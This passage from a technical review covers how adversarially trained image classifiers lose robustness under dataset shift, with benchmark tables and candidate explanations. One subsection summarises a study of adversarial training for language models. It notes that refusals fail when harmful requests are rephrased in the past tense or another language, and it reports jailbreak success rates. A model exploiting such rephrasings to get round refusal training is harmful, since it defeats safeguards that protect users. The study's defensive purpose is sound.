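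| ImageNet, l-infinity: Swin-L | 78.9% | 45.8% | 59.8% | 23.6% |

Robust accuracy falls partly because clean accuracy falls, since an image that the network gets wrong without an attack cannot count as robust. But attacks also succeed more often on the images that the network gets right. The large CIFAR-10 l-infinity network stayed correct under attack on about 76% of the original images it had classified correctly, compared with about 58% of the shifted images it had classified correctly. For Swin-L, a vision transformer, the share fell from 76% to 51%.

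Li and colleagues emphasise that more robust models lose more under shift. The large l-infinity network did lose more robust accuracy than the small one, 26 percentage points compared with 18. But it kept a slightly larger share of its original robust accuracy, 63% compared with 58%. Its lead over the small network shrank from 27 points to 19.

The loss of robustness also varies widely between shifts. For CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, it averaged 38 points on the artistic renditions, 32 under low contrast, 30 under fog and only 9 under Gaussian noise.

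A shift that lowers robustness only mildly on average can lower it drastically for a particular network, and a test on the original images would not reveal this. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with the HAT method had 60.9% robust accuracy on the original images but lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise. Three other networks trained with HAT did not collapse, so the method alone can't be the cause. Similar but milder collapses occurred consistently with two data augmentation schemes, AutoAugment and IDBH, and with one training recipe for vision transformers.

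### A nearly straight line for most shifts

For each shift, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict the models' robust accuracy on the shifted images from their robust accuracy on the original ones. R² was above 0.9 for most shifts. Clean accuracy on the original images also predicted clean accuracy on the shifted ones.

According to the OODRobustBench website, the known trend in clean accuracy did not guarantee a similar trend in robust accuracy, because the two often trade off. The data support treating the two measures separately, since clean accuracy on the original images did not noticeably predict robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images and predicted it only weakly on shifted ImageNet images.

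The line fits less well for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and low contrast, and several of these shifts also cause the largest losses of robustness. To test the effect of model choice, Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis while progressively removing the weaker models. R² fell considerably for CIFAR10-R, noise, fog, frost, glass blur and low contrast. The better models, which come mostly from published work and use more varied training methods, therefore follow the line less closely. Since these are the models people would want to use, testing them directly under these shifts is much safer than relying on the line's predictions.

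Clean accuracy on the original test data sometimes predicts clean accuracy on shifted data better for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. Under Gaussian noise, the R² between the two accuracies was 0.84 for adversarially trained networks and close to 0 for standard ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to standard networks differing widely in how badly noise affects them.

It may also be possible to predict robustness on shifted images without labels for them. Li and colleagues measured how often two robust networks gave the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on the original images predicted agreement on the shifted ones, with an R² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for impulse noise. Earlier researchers had used a similar pattern to estimate clean accuracy from unlabelled images, but Li and colleagues tested agreement under attack on only these two shifts.

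### Where the line would end

As with the unseen attacks, extending each line to 100% robust accuracy on the original images gives an estimated ceiling for current methods:

ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

The ceilings are 66% for CIFAR-10 l-infinity models, 71% for CIFAR-10 l2 models and 43% for ImageNet models.

The two l-infinity networks in the last table illustrate the calculation. From the weaker network to the stronger one, robust accuracy rises by 27.4 points on the original images and by 19.1 on the shifted ones, a slope of about 0.70. A line through these two points predicts that a network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images would have about 65% on the shifted ones, close to the ceiling fitted to all the models. The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 73.71% on the original images, so the line predicts about 46.5% on the shifted ones.

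The ceiling on robust accuracy ranges from almost 0 to 100%, depending on the shift. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is only about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on unshifted test data would add about one point on foggy images.

These ceilings depend on the trend continuing past the most robust models in the benchmark, by about 29 points for CIFAR-10 l-infinity and 40 for ImageNet. They also depend on future models gaining robustness in the same ways as past ones, which a method aimed at dataset shift could change. The endpoint may be unreachable, because some attacks within the usual limit change what a CIFAR-10 image shows. The slopes are better supported than the ceilings because they describe existing models.

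### Which methods beat the line

A network with more ordinary robustness will usually do better on shifted images too. To find out whether a method helps with the shift itself, Li and colleagues used *effective robustness*, the difference between a model's measured result and the one that the line predicts:

effective robustness = R_shifted − β(R_original)

Here R is robust accuracy and β is the fitted line. For example, a network trained with hypersphere embedding had 53.84% robust accuracy on the original images. The line predicted about 33.2% on the shifted images, but the network reached 32.45%, so its effective robustness was −0.7 points. The same network was 16 points above the line for unseen attacks, so doing well against unseen attacks evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on shifted images.

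Most of the other changes also had little effect beyond the line:

| Change | Robust, original images | Robust, shifted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, no extra data | 57.24% | 35.90% | +0.3 |
| The same, with generated images | 66.24% | 42.76% | +0.7 |
| The same, with extra photographs | 66.03% | 42.58% | +0.7 |
| WideResNet-34-10, PGD training | 52.42% | 31.55% | −0.6 |
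| The same, with variation regularisation | 49.92% | 31.84% | +1.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 43.62% | 14.13% | −1.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer (ViT-B) | 45.90% | 18.01% | +1.5 |

Extra training data raised robust accuracy on shifted images by almost seven points, but the gain on the original images predicted nearly all of that increase. Generated images were as useful as real photographs. Similarly, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to the larger WideResNet-106-16 added about three points on shifted images, but less than 0.1 points of effective robustness, which is robust accuracy on shifted images beyond what robust accuracy on the original images predicts.

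Architecture made a clearer difference. ViT-B was 2.3 points more robust than ResNet-152 on the original images and 3.9 points more robust on the shifted ones. TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each image, was the only augmentation method that raised effective robustness on average for both tested architectures. It added one point for a vision transformer. AutoAugment made a WideResNet more robust on the original images but lowered its effective robustness by 1.3 points.

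Classifier mixing, which also did well against unseen attacks, was one point below the line under dataset shift. Training on several attacks at once did not help much either. When combined with a technique designed for domain generalisation, it gave an effective robustness of only 0.5 points.

Methods designed only for corruptions can classify shifted images accurately but provide almost no protection against an attacker. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's list for common corruptions, had 83.5% clean accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 images but 0.5% robust accuracy. A method by Kireev and colleagues had 80.3% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

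### Training on several domains

Networks in OODRobustBench learn from a single dataset. In the experiments of Alhamoud and colleagues, training on several domains might have been expected to help a network cope with a new one. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, gave equal weight to clean and PGD-altered images in training, and tested with AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 2/255:

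| Dataset | Robust, training domains | Robust, unseen domain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 76.0% | 56.7% | 19.3 points |
| OfficeHome | 52.3% | 34.0% | 18.3 points |
| VLCS | 58.8% | 47.1% | 11.6 points |
| TerraIncognita | 52.9% | 4.0% | 48.9 points |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over to unseen domains, which is fair for the first three datasets, given that networks with standard training had less than 1% robust accuracy on the unseen domains. But it isn't true of the wildlife-camera dataset, TerraIncognita, where almost no robustness remained at a new location. TRADES was more robust than PGD training on every unseen domain, by 1 to 6 points, but it still reached only 5.5% on TerraIncognita.

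Alhamoud and colleagues measured the similarity between domains with the Fréchet inception distance and found no good correlation with how well robustness carried over. In a separate medical test with a real shift between data sources, adding adversarial examples to the training data greatly improved robustness on the new source and hardly affected clean accuracy.

The losses on the first three datasets are about as large as those in OODRobustBench. This comparison shows little about whether training on several domains helps, because the images, networks and attack limits all differ, and every network in the table was trained on several domains.

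### Starting from a pretrained model

Many users have too few images to train a robust network from scratch, so they fine-tune a pretrained one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million weights on six small-data tasks. It combined each network and task with two losses and three fine-tuning procedures, for 1,440 configurations. Training used l-infinity attacks at 4/255, and the tests covered clean images, corrupted images and attacks in three norms.

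With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pretraining on large datasets often did best. Adversarially pretrained networks did better when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer. Adversarial pretraining helped larger networks less. TRADES did better than PGD training overall, particularly in large models.

The fine-tuning study favored convolutional networks, while ViT-B did well in OODRobustBench. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. The fine-tuning study tested corruptions and attacks separately, so a network could score well without being robust to attacks on corrupted images.

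*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests SAFT, a method that adapts a pretrained vision transformer by updating only some of its weights, against attacks on shifted data. SAFT had higher accuracy under 20-step PGD than full adversarial fine-tuning on every shift tested, including corruptions, CIFAR-10.1 and the ImageNet part of CINIC-10. It also beat LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so the absolute robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

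Even with pretraining, SAFT's clean accuracy was lower on corrupted images than on the originals. In relative terms, it was 10% lower for CIFAR-10 and 53% lower for Tiny-ImageNet.

### Attacks that start from unrelated images

An attacker can start from an image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. For example, an attacker may want a CIFAR-10 classifier to label a picture of a mushroom "truck" with high confidence, even though CIFAR-10 has no correct label for it. This goes beyond dataset shift because the classes change as well.

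In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested attacks that start from images unrelated to the training data. They attacked 11 networks trained on three datasets, taking starting images from five unrelated sources for each dataset. Against robustly trained networks, these attacks produced the attacker's chosen label up to four times as often as attacks that started from ordinary test images.

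That factor isn't comparable with the losses above, because robust accuracy counts images that keep their correct label, and an unrelated image has none. Sehwag and colleagues instead counted how often the attacker obtained one particular answer, which is usually harder than causing any error. Their result still shows that a network can resist changes to pictures of trucks and animals but be easy to steer on unrelated images, which the usual tests leave out.

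One defence is to reject unfamiliar images before classifying them. The detectors in the study caught close to 85% of unrelated images when the images had not been attacked, but missed up to 99.8% of them after an attack. Including a small number of attacked unrelated images in adversarial training worked better, and the protection extended to image sources not used in training.

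## Why robustness is lost under shift

Robust accuracy can fall on shifted images because a network classifies fewer of them correctly, or because an attacker can more easily change the answers it still gets right. These two effects can have different causes. Li and colleagues measured the combined drop across hundreds of networks but did not explain the extreme cases, such as the collapses under noise.

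### Lost accuracy and added fragility

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the l-infinity list has 93.2% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy on the original images, so 75.9% of its correct answers survive an attack. On shifted images, its clean accuracy is 76.0% and its robust accuracy is 44.4%, which is 26.3 points lower than on the original images. If 75.9% of its correct answers had still survived, its robust accuracy would have been about 57.7%. By this calculation, lost clean accuracy accounts for 13.0 points of the drop in robust accuracy, and greater fragility under attack accounts for 13.3.

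The table applies the calculation to the four networks described in the previous section:

| Network | Fall in robust accuracy | Due to lost clean accuracy | Due to added fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity: WideResNet-70-16 | 26.3 points | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity: small ResNet | 18.0 points | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, l2: WideResNet-70-16 | 24.2 points | 13.8 | 10.4 |
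| ImageNet, l-infinity: Swin-L | 36.2 points | 25.1 | 11.1 |

These are averages over many shifts, and the split may be very different for any one of them. The calculation also assumes that a shift removes robust and fragile correct answers in equal proportion. It probably removes a larger share of the fragile ones, because images near a decision boundary are the easiest for both shifts and attackers to push across it. In the extreme case, the shift would turn only fragile images into errors, and the large CIFAR-10 l-infinity network would lose 17 points of clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. The fragility figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

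The loss of robust accuracy under shift may have the same cause as the loss of clean accuracy, even when it is larger. For the network that Hou and Liu trained at 8/255, raising the attack limit from 0 to 4/255 lowered accuracy by 18 points, and raising it from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered it by another 23. If a shift brought every image closer to the decision boundary by the equivalent of 4/255, clean accuracy would fall by 18 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 23. Researchers could test this explanation on the corruption benchmarks by measuring each image's distance to the boundary before and after corruption and checking whether most distances shrink by a similar amount.

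### Training constrains the loss only near the training images

Adversarial training lowers the loss within ε of each training image. Nothing in its objective limits the loss on a foggy photograph much further away. Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, worked out which shifts the objective does cover. They measured the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance between the original distribution P and the shifted one Q:

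W_p(P, Q) = min over pairings of ( E ‖u − v‖_p^p )^(1/p)

As in the earlier bound for generated images, each original image u gets a partner v, and the pairing makes the distances between partners as small as possible. For p = 2, the result is the root mean squared distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest change in any pixel value within any pair.

The worst shift of size r in that last sense moves every image to the most harmful point within an l-infinity distance of r, which is exactly what an attacker tries to do. A network that resists attacks should therefore also cope with small shifts. The theorem assumes that the loss on the training images changes by at most τ on average when an attacker may move each image by up to 2r. Then, with probability 1 − θ, the worst average loss under any shift up to r differs from the training loss by at most

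τ + M · √( ( (2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · ln 2 + 2 ln(1/θ) ) / n )

Here M is the largest possible loss, d the number of pixel values, n the number of training images, and D the largest total difference between two images, summed over all pixel values.

The theorem supports the direction of the effect but can't predict its size, because its bound gives no information for real images. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values and 50,000 training images, the square root is below 1 only if r² is more than about 7D. Since r cannot exceed 1, D would have to be below 0.15, but an all-black and an all-white image differ by 3,072. Yi and colleagues point out that the bound also fails for large shifts, such as ImageNet-R.

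It also covers only the loss without an attack. If a shift has already moved an image by r, an attacker can reach points r + ε from the original, but training only prepared the network for distances up to ε. Many shifts are large compared with ε. Halving the contrast can change a pixel value from 0.9 to 0.7, and that difference of 0.2 is more than six times the usual limit of 8/255.

Measurements of clean accuracy also show that adversarial training helps most with modest distortions. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, l-infinity training at 2/255 raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions from 57.8% to 73.8%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, tested changes of style and background instead. Ordinary adversarial training raised average accuracy over four datasets from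 71.1% to 71.2%, but lowered accuracy on one of them, NICO, by 2.5 points. Larger perturbations hurt accuracy on NICO badly, unless all images from one domain shared the same perturbation. Wang and colleagues also argue that the Wasserstein distance describes such varied shifts poorly.

### A test of coverage in language models

If adversarial training protects a model only near its training examples, more varied examples should help. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues tested this on large language models in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026). Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but a model may comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training searches hard for the worst perturbation of each prompt but uses too few kinds of prompt.

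To widen the range of training prompts, they used a diffusion language model that can take a harmful answer and generate prompts that might produce it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best, 1,600 in all. They then ran adversarial training on these prompts, perturbing the numerical representations of the words.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Broken by newly generated prompts | Broken by at least one of five attacks |
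|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, fixed prompts | 88% | 88% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts with perturbations | 32% | 36% |

Both parts of the method were necessary for robustness against all five attacks. Training on 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of one lowered the success rate of newly generated prompts from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective prompts gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

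The results support the argument about coverage, but the test favours the new training method, which generates its prompts in the same way as the attack that most often broke the other defences. On CIFAR-10, extra images also raised robust accuracy on shifted data, but by little more than expected from the gain on the original images. The extra images covered the original distribution more densely but did not add fog or drawings.

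### Frequency

Distance from the training images can't fully explain the loss of robustness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost certainly changes at least one of an image's 3,072 pixel values by more than 0.15, nearly five times the usual limit for l-infinity attacks. Yet in Li and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy far less than fog or low contrast did.

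Fog and low contrast differ from noise in their spatial pattern. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe edges and fine texture. Noise contains proportionally more high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low ones. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies, which would make them more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and low contrast.

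Adversarial training could plausibly have this effect because low frequencies dominate photographs. A small perturbation can mask a faint, fine pattern but barely changes a strong, coarse one, so the model can more safely rely on the coarse pattern.

Yin and colleagues added noise with an l2 length of 8 to CIFAR-10 images and varied only its frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, a standard network made less than half as many errors as an adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better. Distance from the original image can't explain the difference, since the noise always had the same length. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Tsuzuku and Sato found the same pattern in 2019.

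Yin and colleagues also trained standard networks with a filter that removed high or low frequencies from the input. These experiments are the most direct tests of the mechanism, because they change the available frequencies without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, removing high frequencies lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 81.9% and under low contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 64.6%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy under every corruption.

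The comparison of standard and adversarial training gives a less tidy picture. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each corruption averaged over five severities:

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |

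The fog result fits the frequency account. Fog lowered the standard network's accuracy by 6 points from its level on the original images, and the adversarially trained network's by 15. But low contrast lowered the standard network's accuracy by 14 points and the adversarially trained network's by only 10, so the adversarially trained network was less accurate there only because it was already less accurate on the original images.

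Yi and colleagues provide better evidence on contrast, because the clean accuracies of their networks differed by only 1.3 points. At the highest severity, l-infinity training lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 16.1% under low contrast and from 67.0% to 41.0% in fog. On ImageNet, they found adversarial training helped with both corruptions. But their standard network averaged 15% on corrupted ImageNet images, while Yin and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 averaged 51% on a similar set, so the ImageNet gains are doubtful.

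Yin and colleagues themselves found the strongest evidence against a purely frequency-based explanation. They trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes this type of failure to noise that destroys the natural statistics of the images. Yin and colleagues suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of an image's content.

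None of these experiments included an attacker, so they are better evidence about lost accuracy than about added fragility. Researchers could add low-frequency and high-frequency noise of equal norm to the test images and run PGD on both sets. If the same share of correct answers stayed correct under attack in both sets, the frequency account would not explain the added fragility.

### Backgrounds and other spurious features

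A network may recognise a duck partly by the water behind it. Water is a *spurious feature* because it often appears with the class in the training images but doesn't define it. Not all spurious features are non-robust features, the faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. A background fills much of the picture, and a small perturbation may hardly affect it. Adversarial training could therefore make a network rely more on backgrounds, which would reduce its accuracy when the backgrounds change.

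Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed how this can happen in linear regression with normally distributed features. The worst-case loss is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖w‖)²

where σ is the typical prediction error without an attack, w the list of weights, c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁². The norm ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length for l2 attacks and the sum of absolute weights for l-infinity attacks.

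Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature carry the same signal. With a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, an l2 attacker can shift the prediction by ε. Splitting the weight equally between the two features reduces the shift to √(0.5² + 0.5²) · ε ≈ 0.71ε, so l2 training favours using both. An l-infinity attacker can shift the prediction by ε with or without the split, so the split doesn't help. But if the spurious feature takes values three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it gives the same signal, and the l-infinity attacker can shift the prediction by only ε/3. In this model, l-infinity training increases reliance on spurious features only when they are larger in scale than the core ones.

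Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten for each norm. One test used objects pasted onto backgrounds from either their own class or a random class and measured the difference in accuracy. Nine of the ten l2 networks and five of the ten l-infinity networks had a larger difference than a standard network. A ResNet-50 trained with an l2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, which places land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, all the l2 networks and 60% of the l-infinity networks had larger accuracy gaps than the standard ones.

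These results are good evidence for l2 training. For l-infinity training, five or six networks out of ten is about what chance would give.

Networks with and without adversarial training kept roughly the same share of their ImageNet accuracy when the images were corrupted. On ObjectNet, adversarially trained networks kept a smaller share than the others. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this difference to ObjectNet breaking spurious correlations between objects and backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the viewpoint, so backgrounds may not be the only cause.

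In another experiment, they tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green, so that the tint was a spurious clue to the class in both the training and test images. Making the clue more reliable raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised accuracy without an attack. Part of a network's measured robustness may therefore come from clues that hold only in the original dataset, and would then be lost under a shift that breaks those clues.

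Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which adversarial perturbations reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious features. Their data model has two classes, with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature that matches it with probability ζ. They trained a linear classifier, perturbed the training data against it, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested both on data in which the spurious feature did not help predict the label.

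- If the spurious feature matched the label very often and separated the classes more clearly than the core feature, both l2 and l-infinity perturbations made the second classifier worse.
- If the spurious feature matched the label only moderately often, l-infinity perturbations helped over a wide range of settings.
- If the core feature separated the classes more clearly, l-infinity perturbations could help even when the spurious feature nearly always matched the label.

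An l-infinity perturbation removes a larger share of a weak spurious signal than of a strong core one. For a rough calculation, suppose each feature averages +1 or −1 depending on its own sign, and that this sign always matches the label for the core feature but only 70% of the time for the spurious one. In class +1, the core feature then averages 1 and the spurious feature averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 lowers both averages by 0.1, which removes a quarter of the spurious signal but only a tenth of the core one. If the spurious feature matches the label 95% of the time, its average is 0.9 and the perturbation removes about a ninth of it, so the difference between the two features nearly disappears. An l2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it doesn't disproportionately reduce the weaker signal.

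Standard adversarial training on the same kind of artificial data gave matching results. But the experiments used linear classifiers with two features, and Wang, Pan and Wang acknowledge that the separability of real images' features is hard to measure. It is therefore hard to tell which of their conditions applies to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

Researchers could test whether spurious features cause added fragility by running adversarial attacks on the images that have pasted backgrounds. If the same share of correct answers stayed correct under attack on matching and random backgrounds, spurious features would explain only the loss of clean accuracy.

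### Shifted images may allow less robustness

For some shifts, even a better network might be less robust on the shifted images than on the originals, contrary to the assumption behind the explanations so far. Yi and colleagues speculate that fog, brightness changes and low contrast shrink the pixel values, so that a perturbation of fixed size becomes relatively larger. This is the scaling effect described earlier for altered datasets, where halving the contrast has almost the same effect as doubling ε.

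In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, ten-step adversarial training reached 50.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 33.2% at 16/255. A perturbation of 8/255 is as large relative to a half-contrast image as 16/255 is to the original, so training and testing on half-contrast images at 8/255 should also give about 33%. This is 17 points lower than at full contrast, even though the network was trained on half-contrast images.

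The contrast-reduced images still contain nearly all the information needed to classify them. Yin and colleagues trained a standard network using AutoAugment without its brightness and contrast changes, and it had 95.3% accuracy under low contrast and 94.6% in fog. So a large loss of clean accuracy on these images is avoidable, at least without adversarial training, but part of the loss of robust accuracy may be unavoidable.

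Retraining would separate the two possibilities. Write R_AB for the robust accuracy of a network trained on distribution A and tested on distribution B, with o for the original images and s for the shifted ones. Then

R_oo − R_os = (R_oo − R_ss) + (R_ss − R_os)

R_oo − R_ss measures how much harder the shifted images are for the training method, and R_ss − R_os measures how much robustness failed to transfer. If R_ss were as high as R_oo, the intrinsic explanation would be wrong for that shift.

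Ding and colleagues measured R_oo and R_ss for saturation, smoothing and gamma correction, and found large differences between them on CIFAR-10. They did not test the networks trained on original images on the altered ones, so R_os is missing. Li and colleagues provide R_oo and R_os for their 23 shifts, but the networks they analyzed were trained on a single source dataset, so R_ss is missing. Combining the two designs would be fairly easy for corruptions, because software can apply fog or noise to all 50,000 training images. The separately collected datasets are harder to use because they are much smaller, and training on less data would itself lower R_ss.

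Even if R_ss were low, another network might still do better. On saturated CIFAR-10 images, for example, PGD training fell well short of what a simple rounding classifier could almost guarantee. The scaling effect also cannot explain every shift. Robust accuracy fell most on artistic renditions, even though many drawings have stronger contrast than photographs.
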